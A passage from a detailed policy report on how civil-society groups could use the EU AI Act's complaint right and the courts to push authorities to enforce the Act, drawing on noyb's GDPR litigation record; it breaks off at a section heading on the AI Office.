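# Strategic complaints and litigation by civil society to enforce the EU AI Act

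## What the AI Act lets a complainant do

Some digital-rights groups and their funders want non-governmental organisations (NGOs) to use the complaint right in the EU's AI Act, and the courts, to make public authorities enforce the Act. Their model is noyb, Max Schrems's group, which has done the same under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, since 2018. In October 2026, for example, noyb announced five complaints against Scale AI in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*.

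The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties start to apply in stages. It bans some practices and sets detailed requirements for high-risk AI systems, which are those used for purposes the Act lists as risky, such as credit scoring or hiring. It also requires that people be able to tell when they are talking to a chatbot or looking at a deepfake. Separate duties cover general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their own products. Most obligations fall on the provider, which develops an AI system and puts it on the market or into service, and fewer fall on the deployer, the company or public body that uses the system under its own authority.

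The Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), amended the Act in July 2026. It changed which authority receives many complaints and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) contains the full amended text with every change marked.

### A product-safety law

The Act is modelled on EU product-safety law, which also covers toys, lifts and medical devices. The provider of a high-risk AI system has to show that the system meets the requirements, affix a CE mark and keep the documentation. A public body, the market surveillance authority, checks afterwards. The Act defines that authority by reference to Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general regulation on product checks. Article 79 treats an AI system that endangers health, safety or fundamental rights as a "product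 presenting a risk". If the authority evaluates such a system and finds a breach, it orders the company to correct, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most.

The AI Act gives affected people few remedies because it is modelled on product-safety law, which protects the public through a case between a regulator and a manufacturer. The person who reported the faulty product is not a party to that case. The Act's section on remedies has only three articles. Article 85 provides a right to complain, Article 86 provides a right to an explanation of certain decisions, and Article 87 extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report infringements.

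### Article 85, clause by clause

Article 85 lets "any natural or legal person" complain, including an individual, a trade union, a competitor or an NGO. The complainant need not have used the system, suffered harm from it or obtained a victim's mandate, and does not have to show a legal interest. This right is broader than the one in the GDPR, which belongs to the person whose data is at stake. An NGO normally needs that person's mandate to complain under the GDPR.

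The complainant must have "grounds to consider that there has been an infringement" of the Act. This doesn't require proof, but presumably requires more than a hunch. The infringement can be of any provision, so a complaint can be about an unlabelled deepfake even if it deceived nobody. But the infringement must already have happened, and a duty that does not apply yet cannot have been broken. In December 2026, that rules out complaints about most of what the Act requires of high-risk AI systems.

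The complaint goes to "the relevant market surveillance authority", which must take it into account in its market surveillance activities, in accordance with Regulation 2019/1020. Under Article 11 of that regulation, authorities choose what to check based on risk, considering complaints alongside other factors such as the company's past record and media reports. They must also have a procedure for following up complaints, and Article 85 of the AI Act leaves each authority to write its own. Article 85 does not expressly give complainants a right to a decision.

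Article 85 applies "without prejudice to other administrative or judicial remedies", so an NGO that complains under the AI Act can still file a GDPR complaint about the same system or support a lawsuit, including a representative action that an approved body brings for consumers.

The right itself is new. Article 85 began to apply on 2 August 2026, eighteen months after the first prohibitions.

### Which authority receives the complaint

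Before the Digital Omnibus on AI, a complaint about an AI system would normally go to a national authority. The AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models, had powers over AI systems only where the same provider had developed both the system and the model it was built on. The new Article 75(1) widens this group of systems and gives the AI Office exclusive competence over them. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation introducing AI Office's exclusive competence* dates the change to 2 August 2026.

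The AI Office now takes AI systems that run on a general-purpose AI model from the same provider or the same corporate group. OpenAI's ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's own models, is the obvious case. Some systems of this kind stay with national authorities:

- systems related to products under EU product legislation, such as medical devices
- safety components of critical infrastructure
- certain systems that law enforcement authorities, border authorities or financial institutions provide
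- systems for the administration of justice

The AI Office also takes complaints about AI systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine, regardless of who made the underlying model. The four exceptions do not apply to these systems. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* lists Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok, LinkedIn, Amazon's store, Google Search and Bing among the services concerned.

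Everything else belongs to national authorities, except that the European Data Protection Supervisor watches over the EU's own institutions. (In its fining proceedings, Article 100 requires it to associate complainants "closely with the proceedings", a role that Article 85 gives nobody.)

Which authority handles a complaint depends on the company as well as the system. The AI Office oversees providers, and it oversees a deployer only if the deployer is also the provider or belongs to the same corporate group. If an employer misuses a chatbot that its developer built on the developer's own model, an NGO may have to file two complaints over one incident, one about the developer with the AI Office and one about the employer with the national authority.

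Under Article 75(2a), a national authority with well-founded reasons to suspect an infringement within the AI Office's remit may ask the AI Office to assess it. The AI Office then has four months to state whether it will use its powers and, if not, why. Its answer goes to the national contact point, and the provision does not entitle the original complainant to see it.

In many countries the more basic problem is finding an authority to complain to. The European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act* calls complaints from individuals "an essential contribution" to enforcement, but many member states missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for designating authorities. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) found that the Commission's list had national contact points for eight of the 27 member states in March 2026. By mid-June, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu,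 nine member states had designated both kinds of authority that the Act requires, twelve had partly done so, and six had designated none.

In Denmark, for example, the transparency rules took effect in August with no supervisor in place, because the bill to create one had lapsed with the March election. Johan Busse, who chairs the Danish Data Ethics Council, pointed out in B.T.'s *EU-regler for kunstig intelligens gælder men dansk klagevej mangler* (2026) that a citizen who finds an unlabelled deepfake has no real way to complain. The ministry expected to reintroduce the bill in the coming parliamentary year.

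### The AI Office's complaints tool

The AI Office has run an online complaints tool since the summer of 2026 for systems under its own competence. According to the European Commission, complainants must state the country where the incident occurred and describe the alleged infringement in detail. They can write in any official EU language and may attach supporting documents. They receive a reference number, confidential treatment and a notice if the complaint falls outside the AI Office's remit. With the complainant's consent, the AI Office may refer the matter to a national market surveillance authority or to a body that protects fundamental rights. The Commission's description contains no deadline and no commitment to investigate. This is consistent with Article 75a, under which the AI Office "may" use its powers following an Article 85 complaint.

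Complainants must give their names and contact details. PPC Land reports that the Commission wants these to assess "standing", which is odd because Article 85 sets no standing test beyond having grounds for the complaint. PPC Land also found that the tool's page lists fewer exceptions to the AI Office's competence than Article 75(1) does, leaving out systems from police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. Someone who relies on the page to complain about a bank's system could therefore complain to the wrong authority, so consenting to referral in advance seems sensible.

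A large NGO that wants publicity will not mind giving its name. Being identified matters more to the people who supply the evidence, because a company under investigation has a right to see the AI Office's file, within limits that protect business secrets. The Commission's detailed procedural rules, still a draft in November 2026, would let companies see the file only through outside advisers, according to *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026). The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) broadly supports the safeguards but recommends stronger protection for third parties who give the Commission information.

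The AI Office may still be able to fine older infringements. It has five years to impose a fine, and for a continuing infringement that period starts on the day the infringement ends. Rijo reports that under the draft, any of six investigative steps would restart the period, up to a limit of ten years.

### The gap for general-purpose AI models

The complaints tool does not cover Articles 53 to 55, which set out the duties of companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Those duties include preparing technical documentation, adopting a copyright policy and publishing a summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. These are probably the most important articles in the Act for an NGO concerned with the safety of frontier models.

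The exclusion appears to follow from the structure of the law. Article 85 covers an infringement of any provision, but complaints under it go to a market surveillance authority, and models have none. Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power over model providers, in a separate section with its own complaint rule. That rule, Article 89(2), gives downstream providers (companies that build an AI system on a model) the right to complain. An NGO could argue that "any provision" includes Articles 53 to 55 and that the AI Office should accept its complaint, but the Commission has already taken the opposite view in its form.

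The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) opened this route on 31 July 2026. The complainant fills in and signs a form, explains why it qualifies as a downstream provider, gives reasons and sends the form by email. Read literally, the definitions let an NGO become a downstream provider by offering a free chatbot built on a commercial model, because anyone who puts an AI system into service under their own name is a provider, even if the system is free. The Commission might well object to a chatbot that exists only to support a complaint, so it would be risky to plan a campaign around this reading. An alliance with a real downstream company would be safer, if one can be found, but that company would be complaining in its own name about a supplier it depends on. PPC Land notes that the supplier can obtain access to the file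 and that the Commission keeps it for ten years after closing the case.

Without such an ally, an NGO has no formal complaint route against a model provider. It can still write to the AI Office, which has a general power to monitor model providers and can follow up on a letter, but the Act gives the sender no right to a reply. Civil society is also represented on the Advisory Forum, a group of outside stakeholders. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Forum elected Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe as one of its two co-chairs on 16 November 2026.

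The scientific panel, a body of independent experts, has more formal weight. Under Article 90, it can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it suspects that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the Act's test for systemic risk. The Commission may then use its powers to assess the matter. An NGO can give the panel evidence, but only the panel can issue an alert.

At the end of November 2025, the Commission launched a whistleblower tool for people with a professional connection to a provider, including employees, contractors, shareholders and board members (Pingen 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Guidance from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, confirms that the tool accepts reports about general-purpose AI models. Whistleblowers can stay anonymous and answer follow-up questions through a secure inbox (European Commission, *AI Act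 Whistleblower Tool*). An NGO cannot file there as an outsider, but it can advise an insider on filing a report.

The AI Office has begun questioning model providers without waiting for complaints. It sent them its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, Uuk reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

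### The right to an explanation

Article 86 lets a person demand an explanation from a deployer that used the output of a high-risk AI system to make a decision affecting them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right does not cover critical infrastructure systems or cases where other EU law already grants the same right. An NGO could gather evidence by helping many rejected applicants request explanations. It is doubtful whether anyone can rely on Article 86 yet, because it formally applies from August 2026 but the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027.

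### What is open to complaint in December 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed duties and added a prohibition, which has applied since 2 December 2026. The Act now bans systems that generate child sexual abuse material and "nudification" apps, which produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if the system exists for that purpose, or if such output is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider lacks reasonable safeguards. A complaint about a general image generator would therefore probably need more than one screenshot to establish a breach.

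The high-risk duties will have a large exemption. A high-risk AI system that is on the market before the duties start to apply to it will be exempt until its design changes significantly. Under recital 39 of the amending regulation, one lawfully marketed unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. A hiring tool that a company launches in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not their design changes.

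| Duty | Applies from | Open to complaint in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Original prohibitions, such as social scoring (Article 5) | 2 February 2025 | Yes |
| Ban on nudification apps and on systems generating child sexual abuse material (Article 5) | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| Transparency about chatbots and deepfakes (Article 50) | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| Marking of AI-generated content (Article 50(2)) | 2 August 2026; 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market before August | Yes |
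| General-purpose AI models (Articles 53 to 55) | 2 August 2025; 2 August 2027 for models already on the market before August 2025 | Only by downstream providers |
| High-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring (Annex III) | 2 December 2027, originally 2 August 2026 | No |
| High-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I) | 2 August 2028, originally 2 August 2027 | No |

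## The case for complaint campaigns, and the objections to them

The case for complaint campaigns rests mainly on noyb's record under the GDPR. In noyb's view, many companies ignore that law because they expect individual users to find a legal case too complicated and expensive. A specialised NGO can bring these cases, and it can choose which ones to pursue, whereas an individual can only bring their own.

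### noyb's method and record

noyb's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) distinguishes standard-setting cases from enforcement actions. Standard-setting cases concern points of law that are still in dispute. noyb designs them to end in a ruling by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) or a decision by the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national data protection authorities sit together. Enforcement actions concern rules that are already clear and that companies break anyway. For these, noyb files similar complaints against many companies in several countries, as it did with 101 complaints about data transfers to the United States. It hopes that companies it has not named will then comply as well.

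Before taking a case, noyb asks how many people it would affect, how likely it is to succeed and how much it would achieve for the effort. It prefers to target the biggest companies and practices common to a whole industry. It also weighs who should complain, when and in which country, and tracks fees, processing times and expertise at different authorities and courts. noyb thinks a lost case can set back the wider cause, so it accepts a serious risk of losing only where the law needs clarifying. Most of the AI Act is untested, so early cases under it would tend to carry that risk.

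By noyb's count, its work has led to about €2 billion in fines since 2018, although many are still uncollected because of appeals. It had 460 pending cases at the end of 2025. It filed 21 new complaints that year, down from 36 in 2024, and says its campaign against Commission plans to loosen the GDPR used up resources.

noyb does this work with a team of twenty, supported by 11 trainees over the year and about 5,400 supporting members. It took in €1.56 million in 2025 and spent €1.28 million, including about €1.02 million on staff. Outside lawyers and court fees cost less than €50,000. About three-quarters of its income came from supporting members' fees and single donations, so noyb depends less on foundations than many NGOs copying its model would.

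The €2 billion in fines probably depends on a few very large decisions, although to a funder it looks like extraordinary value for a budget of this size. noyb's *Annual Report 2024 out now!* (2025) put the total at €1.69 billion, and the increase since then is about the size of one French fine, €325 million against Google over advertising emails in Gmail. That complaint took more than three years. Another, about cookies on Vanity Fair's French website, took almost six years and ended in a fine of €750,000.

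noyb also found that only 1.3% of cases before data protection authorities between 2018 and 2023 ended in a fine. The rate was 6.84% in Slovakia, 0.26% in Ireland and 0.03% in the Netherlands. noyb treats this as proof that authorities need pushing. It could equally discourage anyone from copying the model, since even under a law that obliges authorities to handle complaints, a fine is very rare.

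The figure covers complaints of every quality as well as investigations that authorities opened themselves, so it doesn't measure the chances of a carefully chosen case. France's rate was just 0.10%, yet the French authority fined Google. Fines also seem to influence other companies. In a noyb survey of data protection professionals, 61.5% said fines against other organisations would affect their own company's compliance. So the model can work at a low success rate, provided the NGO picks its cases well and can wait years.

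noyb itself is now looking beyond complaints. It calls collective actions in court its "primary new approach to enforcement".

### The plan for the AI Act

*Towards an AI Act that serves people and society* (2024) sets out a detailed plan for enforcement work under the AI Act. Iwańska, Skoric and colleagues wrote it at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) for the European AI & Society Fund, which gives grants to civil society groups. NGOs had lobbied successfully for the complaint right, and the paper argues that such victories will remain symbolic unless the same groups also work to get the Act enforced.

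The precedent for complaint campaigns is the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. NGOs coordinated their work on that law and gave the Commission research, and some of their recommendations appeared in its investigations. This evidence comes largely from a survey of the NGOs and interviews with their staff, so it partly reflects their own view of their influence. The paper predicts that the Commission will be less receptive on the AI Act, because it and the NGOs disagree about policing, migration and national security.

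The plan begins with a coordination group of NGOs, academics and pro bono lawyers, which ECNL offered to co-lead. The group would hold workshops to choose priorities and prepare a file on each potential case, covering who can sue, in which court, over what harm and at what cost. Funders would pay for the coordination, the research and some test cases, and would consider emergency grants outside their normal cycles.

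The authors wanted a first case in 2025, after the prohibitions took effect, but foresaw that there might not yet be an authority to receive a complaint. Article 85 did not apply until August 2026, so a case in 2025 would have needed a court or another law.

Their list of targets also looks different in December 2026:

- **Prohibited AI systems.** The authors were most interested in remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition cameras that pick people out in public spaces. An NGO can now complain about a suspected breach of the prohibitions.
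- **National laws that allow police to use remote biometric identification.** These are a matter for the courts, since a market surveillance authority cannot strike down a law.
- **The exemption for national security.** A direct challenge at the CJEU needed a member state's help within two months of the Act's publication, which the authors thought unlikely. An NGO can still try to get a national court to refer a question about the exemption's scope.
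- **Loopholes for law enforcement and migration.** The authors suggested national courts, the CJEU or the EU Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies.
- **High-risk AI systems.** This covers systems that break the requirements and providers that wrongly declare their system exempt. Both have to wait until at least December 2027.
- **General-purpose AI models.** The authors had in mind poor risk assessments and models that the Commission fails to designate as posing systemic risk. As PPC Land reports, the AI Office's complaints form excludes the model providers' duties.

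So only the first target on the list suits an Article 85 complaint today.

Evidence will be harder to get than it was for noyb's best-known campaigns. Anyone can visit a website and record its cookie banner, but an outsider can't watch a welfare office or a police force use a risk-scoring system. Iwańska and colleagues therefore want funders to match NGOs with technical experts, and they recommend working with investigative journalists.

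noyb's research on the Austrian credit agency CRIF shows another way in. More than 2,400 people agreed to donate their data, and with their consent noyb obtained copies from CRIF, which gave it over 28,000 scores to examine. Its first evaluation found that men scored significantly worse than women and that people in cities scored lower than people in the countryside. A similar exercise could work for any AI system that scores large numbers of people who have a right to see their data.

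### Who supports it

Many groups want strong enforcement of the AI Act, but that doesn't mean they support complaint campaigns. Access Now, the consumer organisation BEUC and the Hermes Center wrote to the Commission and member states to demand independent national authorities. A complaint campaign would need such authorities, but the letter, as Iwańska and colleagues describe it, was about how governments set them up. They also report that AlgorithmWatch, Amnesty Germany and BEUC were pressing for stricter German rules on biometric identification, and that AlgorithmWatch and the Panoptykon Foundation had worked on what AI transparency should look like in practice. All of this is advocacy about the rules, which is not enough to count these groups as supporters of an Article 85 strategy.

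The same goes for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of digital-rights groups. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) says the network focused in 2025 on protecting digital-rights legislation in what it calls an era of deregulation. Defending a law takes time from the same few specialists who would work on enforcing it, as noyb found in 2025.

Iwańska and colleagues are wary of including longtermist organisations, which give great weight to humanity's long-run future, and the related effective altruism movement in the alliance. They say these groups have a lot of influence with institutions and draw attention away from the harms AI already causes, towards hypothetical "existential threats". They advise NGOs to clarify their approach before joining coalitions with such groups and ask funders to consider the same concern. They also want the Commission to define civil society so that longtermist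 organisations can't take civil society's seats on the Advisory Forum.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as a risk. When several groups, including the Future of Life Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology, drafted a joint contribution to the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, one objection was that its part on risk assessment was not grounded in fundamental rights.

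The Act covers both systemic risks from advanced models and everyday discrimination, and the ECNL plan targets both. Groups that focus on one or the other also share some practical interests. The Future of Life Institute is known for its work on extreme risks, but the protection it wants for informants would help complainants whichever harm they care about.

### Relying on older laws

A more cautious view is that NGOs should rely mainly on the GDPR, equality law and other legislation that predates the AI Act. Iwańska and colleagues come close to this view. They want NGOs to test the new right to complain under Article 85, but say its limits show how important the existing laws are, "especially the GDPR". Authorities don't have to issue a decision on these complaints. The Act's prohibitions also have gaps. For example, the ban on sorting people by biometric data does not cover inferences about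 gender, health or disability. A system the Act doesn't prohibit can still break data protection or anti-discrimination law.

noyb took this approach in 2025, when it brought its AI cases under the GDPR or criminal law. One of its successes concerned automated credit scoring, a use that the AI Act lists as high-risk. The credit agency KSV1870 had rated an Austrian consumer automatically, and an energy company had then automatically refused him a contract. noyb complained in August 2024. The Austrian authority found a breach of the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions and ordered KSV1870 to explain the rating. Under the AI Act, an NGO could not yet complain that such a system fails the high-risk requirements.

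The order stops KSV1870 from running automated credit checks on this complainant without consent, but it doesn't take the scoring system off the market. The GDPR lacks that remedy, whereas a market surveillance authority acting under the AI Act could withdraw the system for everyone.

noyb's other AI cases have gone less smoothly. Its 2024 complaints about Meta's plan to train AI on users' data led the Irish authority to halt the plan temporarily, but Meta announced in May 2025 that it would go ahead. In March 2025 noyb complained about ChatGPT, which had described a Norwegian man as the convicted murderer of two of his children. Norway's authority passed the case to Ireland, and it was still pending when noyb published its annual report.

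The GDPR also applies only where someone processes personal data, so it is of little use against a chatbot that doesn't disclose that it is a machine, or an unlabelled AI video of an event that never happened. It may become weaker too, because in November 2025 the Commission proposed a narrower definition of personal data and an easier legal basis for training AI on such data, in a package separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI.

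NGOs can combine the laws. Iwańska and colleagues recommend researching how the AI Act could work with the GDPR and equality legislation. Where personal data is involved, an NGO with limited money would do well to prioritise a GDPR complaint, because the authority has to deal with it. It could add an AI Act complaint if the same facts support one.

### The objection to enforcement on an industrial scale

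Leiser's *From Individual Rights to Industrial Litigation*, published in May 2026 by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, criticises the direction that GDPR enforcement has taken. The centre is a think tank within the law firm Hunton, funded by the firm, more than 85 member companies and consulting projects. The paper is about collective action under the GDPR, but much of its reasoning could apply to complaint campaigns.

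He starts from the fact that under the GDPR, authorities investigate complaints and courts hear claims, but no general rule determines which should go first or how much weight one must give to the other's findings. National courts also disagree about which kinds of distress or loss of control deserve compensation, so it is rational to sue where the threshold is lowest. AI tools also make it easy to find possible infringements and draft complaints.

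An organisation that litigates regularly can therefore take the same grievance from an authority to a court and then to a collective action. A company that wins in one forum can still be challenged in another, which Leiser calls "perpetual contestability". He attributes this to the design of the system rather than to bad motives among NGOs. He would keep collective redress, but with clearer rules on harm and on the order of proceedings, transparency about funding, and admissibility tests that filter out attempts to reopen settled disputes.

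Leiser is probably right that volume is becoming a problem. He cites the Bavarian authority, which received 9,746 complaints and tip-offs in 2025, 61% more than the year before, and the Hamburg authority, where complaints rose by 62% to 4,220. Both authorities attribute the increase partly to AI tools. But these tools are available to the general public, and noyb filed only 21 complaints in all of 2025. The evidence for repeated litigation is weaker. Leiser illustrates it with a stylised sequence of events, and for the Netherlands, his main example of a permissive system, he cites a count of only nine privacy-related collective actions by July 2023.

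Article 85 removes one of the incentives that worry him, because a complainant gets no compensation. But it also makes his concern more pressing, because people can complain without having been harmed and without a mandate. They can also have a chatbot write the complaint. Hundreds of near-identical complaints could easily overwhelm a new authority with a small staff, so a campaign would be wise to file a few well-documented ones.

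### The dispute over noyb's mandates

Belgium's data protection authority objected more specifically that noyb was manufacturing its complainants. Under Article 80(1) of the GDPR, an NGO can complain on behalf of a person who gives it a mandate. Article 80(2) lets member states allow NGOs to act without a mandate, but neither Austria nor Belgium has done so.

In 2021 noyb began filing hundreds of complaints about cookie banners, using software that scanned websites and generated the documents. According to the Belgian DPA (2026), the complainant in the case against the Flemish public broadcaster VRT was a noyb trainee when the project began.

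In 2024 the authority dismissed two noyb complaints as an abuse of rights, but it ruled on the merits of others that noyb had filed differently and ordered the news publisher Mediahuis to change its cookie banners. Mediahuis appealed, and in March 2025 the Market Court, part of the Brussels Court of Appeal, found that noyb had abused its right to complain and annulled the order. The authority then dismissed 16 more complaints, and nobody appealed.

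The Belgian argument is a serious one. A person with a grievance is supposed to mandate an organisation that can help. noyb instead chose its targets first and then found complainants among its own staff and trainees. If that is acceptable, NGOs can largely get around a member state's decision not to let them complain on their own initiative.

The Austrian authority, which had first received the VRT complaint, objected to its dismissal, arguing that in a country without the Article 80(2) option, an NGO can hardly tackle a widespread infringement except by looking for it systematically and then filing complaints. An unlawful banner is also unlawful regardless of why the visitor opened the page.

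The two authorities could not agree, so the case went to the EDPB. Its *Binding Decision 1/2026* (May 2026) overruled the Belgian authority. Under CJEU case law, an abuse of rights requires that a person met a rule's formal conditions without achieving its purpose, and intended to gain an advantage by creating those conditions artificially. The EDPB accepted that noyb had played the leading role and used automated means. But the complainant had given a valid mandate and had brought a suspected infringement to an authority's attention, which is the purpose of the right to complain.

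In assessing intention, the EDPB refused to separate noyb's aims from the complainant's. It placed the burden of proof on the authority and found no concrete evidence that noyb was serving its donors or board instead of the complainant. Nobody had shown that noyb or the complainant was seeking money either. The Belgian authority, which welcomed the legal certainty, must now examine the complaint on its merits. However, the EDPB limited its ruling to this case and may decide differently in others, even between the same parties.

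Business lawyers were less pleased. McCann FitzGerald's *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints* warns that any activist body can now copy the model on a large scale, and that authorities will find it very hard to dismiss the resulting complaints as abusive. That seems a fair reading of the decision. But the firm objects to who starts the case, and a company whose cookie banner complies with the law has much less to fear from a complaint.

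The CJEU had already limited authorities' power to turn away frequent complainants. The GDPR lets an authority refuse "excessive" requests. Hunton's *CJEU Rules on Excessive Requests* describes how the Austrian authority used this rule against a man who sent it 77 similar complaints about different companies in roughly 20 months. noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* (2025) says the authority had set a limit of two complaints a month.

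The CJEU rejected this approach in *Österreichische Datenschutzbehörde v F R* (C-416/23, 2025). A large number of complaints is not enough to justify a refusal; the authority must show, from all the circumstances, that the person had an abusive intention. However, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access*, the court held in March 2026 that a company may refuse a request for personal data if the person's only purpose is to claim compensation.

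Article 85 of the AI Act avoids the dispute over mandates, because an NGO can complain in its own name. It does not need to recruit a trainee as the complainant, and a country cannot block the complaint by declining an option like Article 80(2) of the GDPR. The general ban on abusing EU rights still exists, but it would be hard to apply to an organisation that openly reports an infringement and asks for nothing for itself.

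## Whether a complaint can make an authority act

An NGO can easily file an Article 85 complaint, but it has few means of making the authority act on it. This is probably the weakest point in the plan to copy noyb, because noyb can take a data protection authority that ignores a complaint to court.

### What the GDPR guarantees

Article 77 of the GDPR gives people the right to complain to a data protection authority about the use of their data, and Article 78 gives them the right to go to court afterwards. The AI Act has a version of the right to complain but not of the right to go to court.

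| | GDPR | AI Act, Article 85 |
|---|---|---|
| What the authority must do | Investigate the complaint as far as appropriate | Take the complaint into account in its market surveillance |
| What the complainant hears | Progress or outcome within three months | Depends on the authority's own procedure |
| If the authority stays silent | The complainant can sue | No rule in the Act |
| If the complainant disagrees with the decision | The complainant can sue | No express right to a decision |

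In its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023 (C-26/22 and C-64/22), the CJEU held that courts must be able to review in full the substance of a data protection authority's decision on a complaint. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, kept records of people's discharge from debt after insolvency for three years, although the public register deletes them after six months. Two people complained to the data protection authority of the state of Hesse, which found nothing wrong, and they sued. The CJEU rejected the authority's argument that a complaint was much like a petition, so a court could check only that the authority had dealt with it and sent an answer.

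In September 2024 the CJEU limited what complainants can demand, in another case from Hesse (C-768/21). A savings bank employee had repeatedly looked at a customer's data without permission. The bank disciplined her and the authority took no further action, but the customer wanted the bank fined. The court held that an authority doesn't have to fine a company or take other corrective measures if these aren't needed to remedy the breach and ensure compliance, for instance because the company has already fixed the problem. A GDPR complainant can therefore insist on a decision that holds up in court, but not on a penalty.

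### Suing an inactive authority

Using these rights can take years. noyb's *Years of inactivity in “Pay or OK” cases* (2025) describes two complaints from August 2021 about the news sites t-online.de and faz.net, which made visitors choose between accepting tracking and paying. The authority in North Rhine-Westphalia confirmed that it had received the first complaint, but more than a year later told noyb that it never had. In May 2025 it issued a decision saying that it could not decide yet. The Hessian authority, which had the second complaint, cited the complexity of the case and possible future guidelines. Lower Saxony's authority had already decided a similar complaint in 2023. The complainant sued both the North Rhine-Westphalian and Hessian authorities in June 2025, and noyb's latest annual report lists both suits as pending.

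noyb's complaint against Facebook is older still. noyb filed it when the GDPR took effect in May 2018, and the Irish authority produced a draft decision in 2021. Other authorities objected, so the case went to the EDPB, which decided in December 2022 that the Irish authority should also have investigated Facebook's use of sensitive data. The Irish authority sued the EDPB for overreach and lost in the EU's General Court on 29 January 2025. It must now investigate, more than six and a half years after the complaint.

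The Irish authority has to investigate because the EDPB can bind it. The AI Act's equivalent, the European Artificial Intelligence Board, only gives advice. The Commission can review one country's measure against an AI system if another country objects, but that doesn't help when the first country takes no measure.

The GDPR lets people go to court when an authority fails to act, and more are doing so, though the route is slow and uncertain. In Austria, where the authority has six months to decide, complaints to the Federal Administrative Court about its inaction rose from 56 in 2024 to 108 in 2025, according to E+H's *Data Protection Supervision 2025*. noyb says that many courts would rather not deal with such cases and use increasingly aggressive arguments to reject them.

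### Building a duty to act under the AI Act

Article 79 of the AI Act offers the best argument that authorities must act. If a market surveillance authority has "sufficient reason" to consider that an AI system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it "shall" evaluate whether the system complies with the Act. An NGO could therefore support its complaint with tests that anyone can repeat, statements from victims and an expert opinion, so that the authority can't plausibly deny having sufficient reason.

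However, the authority itself judges whether the reason is sufficient, and the Act doesn't specify who can challenge its judgement. Some infringements also fall outside Article 79 because they endanger nobody in particular. For example, a shop's chatbot that doesn't disclose that it is a machine breaks the transparency rules, but is hard to describe as a risk to fundamental rights.

Regulation 2019/1020 requires each authority to have a procedure for following up on complaints, but the procedure doesn't guarantee any particular result. Asking for it in writing before filing is still worthwhile, because an authority that has promised to reply within two months, for example, will find it harder to justify silence.

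The same regulation gives companies much stronger rights. An authority must normally hear a company before taking a measure against it, give reasons and explain how to challenge the measure. Recital 34 of the EU's amending regulation confirms that these rights also protect AI providers in proceedings before the AI Office. Acting on a complaint can lead to a lawsuit from the company, whereas ignoring it may have no legal consequences, so a cautious official has a reason not to act.

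National administrative law might fill the gap, but it varies. German courts generally hear a claim about an authority's inaction only from someone who asserts a right of their own, which an NGO acting in the public interest usually lacks unless a statute gives it standing. Austrian law similarly requires a right to a decision. Dutch law looks more promising because an interested party can ask an authority to enforce the law and challenge a refusal in court. An NGO can qualify through the interests it defends under its articles of association and in its actual work. Complaining in the Netherlands may therefore make sense when a system is on sale across the EU, provided a Dutch authority has the power to act. That wouldn't guarantee a penalty, since the Dutch data protection authority rarely fines anyone.

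That leaves Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which guarantees an effective remedy to everyone whose rights under EU law have been violated. In *Deutsche Umwelthilfe* (C-873/19, 2022), the CJEU held that an environmental NGO must be able to challenge in court a German authority's approval of Volkswagen emissions software, even though German law gave it no standing. Like AI Act enforcement, that case involved a public authority applying product rules, but the court relied on Article 47 together with the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives environmental groups access to justice and has no equivalent for AI.

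An older case, *Peter Paul* (C-222/02, 2004), supports the opposite view. People who had lost deposits in a failed German bank blamed the regulator for poor supervision. The CJEU accepted a German rule that the regulator acted only in the public interest, so depositors could not claim that it owed them better supervision. A government could argue that market surveillance also serves only the public interest. It could also cite recital 170 of the AI Act, which assumes that EU and national law already provide remedies. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85* presents this recital alongside the right to complain.

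A person harmed by an AI system would have a better case than an NGO, because they can invoke their own right to privacy or non-discrimination. Article 85 doesn't require the complainant to be a victim, but an NGO that expects to go to court should probably file together with one. Even then, a national court might well ask the CJEU for guidance before ruling, which would add a year or two.

### Making the AI Office act

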